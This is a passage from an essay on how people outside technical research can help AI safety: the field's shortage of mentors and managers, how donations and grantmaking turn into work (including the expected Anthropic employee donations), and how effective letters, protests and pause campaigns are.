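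Employers in the interviews most trusted recommendations from people who had worked directly with the candidate. They feared bad hires because these would use up the supervision they were short of. This reliance on recommendations helps people who get into a well-known fellowship. According to Zurek, MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

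Some of the larger organisations in the MATS interviews could have managed more people, but internal rules on headcount stopped them from hiring. Interviewees also expected AI to reduce their need for juniors in routine technical work within two to five years. They said that experienced engineers get more out of AI agents because they notice badly designed code that juniors often accept.

A research manager can relieve this shortage without being a leading researcher. At MATS, research managers talk regularly with fellows and mentors, help them communicate with each other, help the fellows stay productive and discuss what the fellows should do next. Mentors can then concentrate on questions that need scientific judgement. If this halved the time a mentor spent on each junior, the senior researcher in the example could supervise eight people instead of four. One research manager at MATS had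 decided against a research career after a PhD, but had most enjoyed being around researchers and talking about their work.

The role isn't open to everyone, though. That manager had a PhD, and somebody who has never worked with researchers might not notice that a project has stalled. Among people without technical expertise, it probably suits recent graduates less well than experienced professionals who have managed technical teams. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, an earlier MATS report based on 31 interviews, found in 2024 that organisations with 10 to 30 staff were already prioritising managers and communicators alongside researchers.

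There is less evidence about support staff. An 80,000 Hours adviser writes in *How to have an impact when the job market is not cooperating* that management capacity is a big bottleneck at many organisations. But an operations assistant usually needs less expert supervision than a junior researcher, so this bottleneck may be less severe for support roles.

### More organisations, larger ones or fewer entrants

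Zurek argues that the field can grow only if people found new organisations or expand existing ones. Either way, it needs leaders and operations staff. A new organisation needs a director and someone to handle its contracts, payroll and hiring before it can offer many junior jobs, so at first it competes with existing organisations for the same scarce people. Incubators support founders, but founders usually need credibility to win a place or funding, and they usually gain it through research programmes that reject most generalists. Zurek found no solid evidence that AI safety has too few founders, and the field may instead have too little support for the ones it has.

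Expanding an existing organisation looks like the quicker option, since it already has a director, a payroll and some managers. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, though Zurek suspects that faster growth could lower quality. New philanthropic money would make both kinds of growth more affordable but wouldn't supply the managers. Ula Zarosa pointed out in reply to Nick that an organisation that hires people just because they want jobs may spend more on them than their work is worth.

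More training helps if it produces people who can manage others. Another course for juniors who need supervision would mostly add to the number of applicants waiting for jobs. Some employers in the MATS Research interviews wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates as a three-month fellowship. Others wanted mentors to write structured evaluations of each fellow. These changes would improve selection but wouldn't create more jobs.

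Short paid contracts could help both applicants and organisations. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes a freelance web designer's six months of effort, including two volunteer projects for AI safety organisations, which had produced some promising leads but no confirmed paid work. Mark Aiken, an experienced professional who commented on the post, suggested that organisations hire outsiders for limited tasks, such as writing a communications strategy or reviewing legal templates. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, thought applicants should clearly demonstrate success in the kind of work they wanted, and a contract would let them do that. Somebody would still have to brief the contractor and check the work, but the organisation would risk much less than with a permanent hire. Payment matters because long unpaid trials favour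 people who can afford them.

Discouraging people from entering the field would save applicants time, but it wouldn't fill any vacancies and might put off the wrong people. Ball was tempted to tell anyone unsure of their fit not to apply. The 80,000 Hours staff member objected that some good candidates, including many women and people from ethnic minorities, would then rule themselves out. West had a similar problem with the phrase "highly skilled generalist", because whether people thought it described them seemed to depend more on confidence than on skill.

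Employers could avoid much of this by publishing how many people applied for each post, how many reached each stage and what the rejected applicants lacked. If a recent graduate learned that 60 applicants with similar résumés had been rejected at the first stage, they might spend the two hours on something else. A finance director would have good reason to apply after learning that no applicant in the last two rounds had managed a budget.

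## Donating and campaigning from outside the field

### How a donation becomes work

People can donate to AI safety without competing for a job or taking up a manager's time. But their money reduces risk only through the work other people do with it, such as when an organisation hires someone. Donors can give directly to an organisation or to a fund whose grantmakers choose among organisations. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours, describes how grantmakers read proposals, look for promising people, and sometimes think up a project and then find someone to run it. They also talk to people who have worked with the applicant, decide whether to attach conditions to a grant, and stay in touch after paying it.

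Suppose each employee costs the organisation $150,000 a year. A gift of $10,000 then pays for about three and a half weeks of one employee's work. If a large foundation would have paid for those weeks anyway, it can now spend $10,000 on the next project on its list, so the donor has in effect funded that project instead. It may be nearly as good, but if the foundation has nobody free to assess it, the $10,000 stays in the bank.

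Grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, routinely tell 80,000 Hours that a shortage of staff limits how much they give. Donors gave AI safety about $9 million in 2017. Coefficient alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and planned to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. Julian Hazell, then a grantmaker there, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world were seriously evaluating AI safety grants. As Coefficient's technical safety team tripled in size, its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. Hazell thought each dollar was still doing about as much good, but only the funder's own staff have judged this. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, most of which would otherwise not be granted until a year later.

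Few people without technical or policy expertise could get a grantmaking job soon. Even junior posts are hard to get, and they require a basic understanding of AI safety and good judgement about people and plans. A former recruiter or investor who learns the field has a better chance. Small donors who choose their own projects do a little unpaid grantmaking. This helps most when they know something the grantmakers don't, perhaps because they have worked with the applicant. Otherwise they may pick a project that several funders have already turned down for good reasons.

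Todd gives METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, as an example of what donors can support. He said that it had about 30 potentially valuable projects but enough staff for only one or two a quarter. At that rate, finishing them would take roughly four to seven and a half years. These figures alone show a shortage of staff, which money relieves only if METR can hire. If METR has found good researchers but can't match the salaries that AI companies offer them, donations would help at once. If it can't find suitable people, or has nobody to supervise them, another $1 million would do little to speed up the projects. Donors could ask METR whom it would hire with the extra money and why it hasn't hired them yet.

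METR has an unusual need for independent donors. It told the news site Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and that in practice it is usually stricter. This restriction matters because the field's next big donors will probably come from an AI company.

### Giving before Anthropic's staff do

Many early employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, are sympathetic to effective altruism and have promised to give away much of their wealth. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (December 2025), Jeff Kaufman concluded that other donors should therefore give sooner. Kaufman, who works in biosecurity and normally gives away 50%, was thinking of using savings to give more that year.

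He imagined a charity that would get $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could split it evenly between the two years or give it all this year. Either way, the charity gets $100,000 from the donor this year. The other $100,000 would add 9% to its budget this year but only 1% next year. Charities also need time to grow, so early money can help them prepare to use later money well.

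If a given percentage increase in the budget always does the same amount of good, the second $100,000 does almost nine times as much good this year as it would next year. If the new donors never appear and other people give $1 million again, splitting the gift would have done slightly more good. But the loss is so small that, on these figures, giving everything now is the better bet if the new money has more than about a 10% chance of arriving.

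Some people who replied to Kaufman doubted that the money would arrive. One saw a 50% chance that Anthropic would never list its shares. Another observed that few people under 40 have given away millions after a windfall.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that it sold them at $83 each and that they closed at $87.64 four days later. About half of the staff take part in a scheme for donating shares. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff, and one for each pledged by newer staff. TechCrunch estimates that the pledges and the company's contribution were together worth about $76 billion when the shares stood at $95, which comes to about $70 billion at $87.64. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would be $700 million.

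Little of this money has reached charities yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Some will put them into donor-advised funds, which let donors take the tax deduction now and choose the charities later, with no deadline. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but the company calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its filing. Staff may also prefer other causes, and poverty and animal welfare charities are preparing for the money too. So Kaufman's argument still holds in December 2026, but perhaps only for about six more months.

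Sam Anschell of Coefficient Giving drew a different conclusion from the same prospect in February 2026. He expected earning to give to lose some of its value, because if funding doubled, the next project to be funded might be only half as cost-effective. He thought it was a great time to move into direct work, above all to start organisations that could later use large sums, and that people who started now would have the experience employers wanted when the money arrived. This is good advice for an experienced manager who can found or expand an organisation, but it is less useful to a junior generalist whom employers keep rejecting, at least until the new money creates more jobs. And someone who has to keep their present job gives up no opportunity for direct work by donating, even if each dollar does half as much good as before.

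People have acted on such a prospect before. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, promised large grants to EA and AI safety projects. FTX collapsed in 2022, and he is now serving 25 years in prison for fraud. One EA Forum commenter recalled that many people had stopped earning to give in order to start AI safety organisations. A few months later funding was back at its old level, and many more people were competing for it. The commenter guessed that perhaps hundreds had made costly decisions they would not have made without FTX's money. Anthropic sells a real product, and although some FTX grants were clawed back, Kaufman told Transformer that this would not happen to donations of legitimately earned shares. But Anthropic's share price fell by almost 10% over its second and third trading days. Someone who earns to give would be wise to wait for a signed grant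 before resigning.

### What the large donors leave out

Todd noted in January 2025 that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from one foundation, Good Ventures, through Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including that of many Republican-leaning think tanks, and as a private foundation it can't fund political campaigns. Coefficient has estimated that the projects it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. This is Coefficient's own estimate, but it makes sense if Good Ventures can't or won't fund those projects.

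Donations from Anthropic employees may leave some of the same gaps. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicted in March 2026 that groups critical of AI companies, such as PauseAI and MIRI, would get little of the money, while groups that test models or study alignment could get a lot. If so, a small donor who agrees with the critics has less reason to worry that large donors would fund those groups anyway.

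Direct gifts to American political candidates are another case, because the law caps them. A citizen or permanent resident can give a candidate at most $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election, however rich they are. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* explains that candidates value this money because they control how it is spent, whereas outside groups have to plan their advertising without consulting the campaign. Anthropic's staff had made 302 such donations by the end of March 2026, worth over $880,000, but the cap prevents them from making up for other people who don't give.

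### From a letter to a law

People with no money to spare can still campaign, but a volunteer's letter to a legislator must lead to several further steps before it affects AI risk. Staff in the legislator's office read it and count it with others on the same subject. If enough letters arrive, the legislator may agree to a meeting, sign a public statement or question a minister. A few legislators may then propose a bill, which a majority has to pass and officials have to enforce.

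There is experimental evidence that pressure from constituents can change votes. Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, randomly chose which Michigan legislators would get calls from constituents in favour of an anti-bullying bill. Those chosen were about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. AI companies lobby much harder than opponents of anti-bullying bills do, so the effect on an AI bill could be a good deal smaller.

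Suppose 200 people spend half an hour each and have the full effect on one legislator, which is a generous assumption. If there is a 2% chance that a single vote decides the bill, their 100 hours have about a 1 in 400 chance of changing the result. That is an excellent use of their time if the law would greatly reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but a poor one if it would only make companies publish another report.

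Protests can also work, at least for some movements. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam and colleagues (2013) studied the April 2009 rallies of the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, by comparing places where it rained that day with places where it stayed dry. Dry places had bigger rallies, and they later gave Republicans more votes and had representatives who voted more conservatively. But the Tea Party could work through one of the two main parties, while campaigners on AI have no such ally.

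### What campaign groups ask for and achieve

Most groups begin with small requests. Irreplaceable, an American campaign, asked people to sign a demand and join a walkout on 20 October 2026, and promised in *National Walkout to Freeze AI* to tell them the nearest site. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) covered the rally outside OpenAI's headquarters, part of a nationwide protest that also called on Congress to regulate AI. PauseAI, which wants a moratorium on the most advanced systems, drew around 1,000 people to a rally on 21 November, according to Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026). ControlAI, which focuses on legislators, helps supporters write to their representatives.

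The pool of potential campaigners is far larger. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults, or about 170 million people, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. However, answering a poll takes much less effort than writing a letter.

One more person in a crowd of 1,000 makes little difference. Volunteers who can organise probably contribute more, for example by booking the venue, keeping the list of names and calling people who came once and never returned. A junior generalist can do this without first getting a job in the field, and it would give them a track record to show employers.

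The best-known success of AI campaigners in the United States came in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. 80,000 Hours counts the campaign against such a moratorium among the field's most influential work and says it relied on philanthropic money. State officials from both parties also opposed the proposal, so nobody can say how much campaigners' letters and calls contributed.

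In Britain, PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. Two months later it published an open letter in which 60 parliamentarians accused the company of breaking an international safety pledge. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. These campaigns show that small groups can get legislators' attention, but that is still several steps short of a law. ControlAI's paid staff did much of the persuading in private meetings, so its success provides little evidence of what an ordinary volunteer adds.

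Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups are badly short of money, and that this makes them too cautious to act while there is still time to slow AI down. Vael Gates founded one of these groups, Humans in Control. The groups themselves wrote most of the summaries in the post, and nobody has verified them.

### Polarisation, slogans and the case for a pause

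Campaigns can also do harm if they turn AI safety into a left-wing cause, because conservative legislators may then oppose measures they would otherwise have supported. Irreplaceable's partners for the walkout included the Sunrise Movement, the Women's March and a group called Schools Drop ICE. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, published on the conservative site HotAir, Welborn (2026) had already mocked a protest in September. Campaigners can reply that the AP-NORC poll found majorities in both parties who thought AI was moving too fast. That makes polarisation avoidable, but it also means campaigns could lose bipartisan support. A volunteer in a conservative district might do better to write as a local parent or business owner than on behalf of a coalition.

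Protest slogans can also prompt the wrong policy. The London march on 5 December demanded AI regulation and, partly on environmental grounds, a halt to the expansion of data centres. A government could respond by limiting electricity use and do nothing about loss of control over AI. Supporters of protest can answer that crowds only have to make the subject urgent, and that specialists can then write the law. This works if the specialists are involved when legislators start drafting, so protest groups need some contact with policy organisations.

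The hardest objection to answer is that campaigners get little feedback. They can count marchers and signatures, but they can't see what legislators would have done without the campaign, and a group could spend years on a method that doesn't work. Groups with enough volunteers could test their letters as Bergan and Cole tested calls, by randomly choosing which legislators receive them first and comparing what the two sets do.

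Two staff members at 80,000 Hours have also doubted the most ambitious demand, a pause. In the 2025 discussion of the organisation's new strategy, one agreed that a pause would probably be good if everyone joined and somebody could enforce it. But they were pessimistic about the whole world giving up such a profitable technology, and told readers that trying for this "would be a bad strategy". The other doubted that a really effective pause was achievable. A year later, Todd was calling for political support for a pause.

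The two positions are closer than they seem. The 2025 comment was about stopping development everywhere, perhaps for a long time, while Todd wants governments to be ready to pause when AI begins to speed up its own development. The same staff member had also said that the new strategy included working out how a pause could function, and imagined that a crisis like COVID might make one politically possible. But Todd's version would need rival companies and countries to stop together, and "Freeze AI Now" doesn't explain how they would. A volunteer who accepts both points could ask a legislator to fund ways of checking whether AI developers abroad have stopped.
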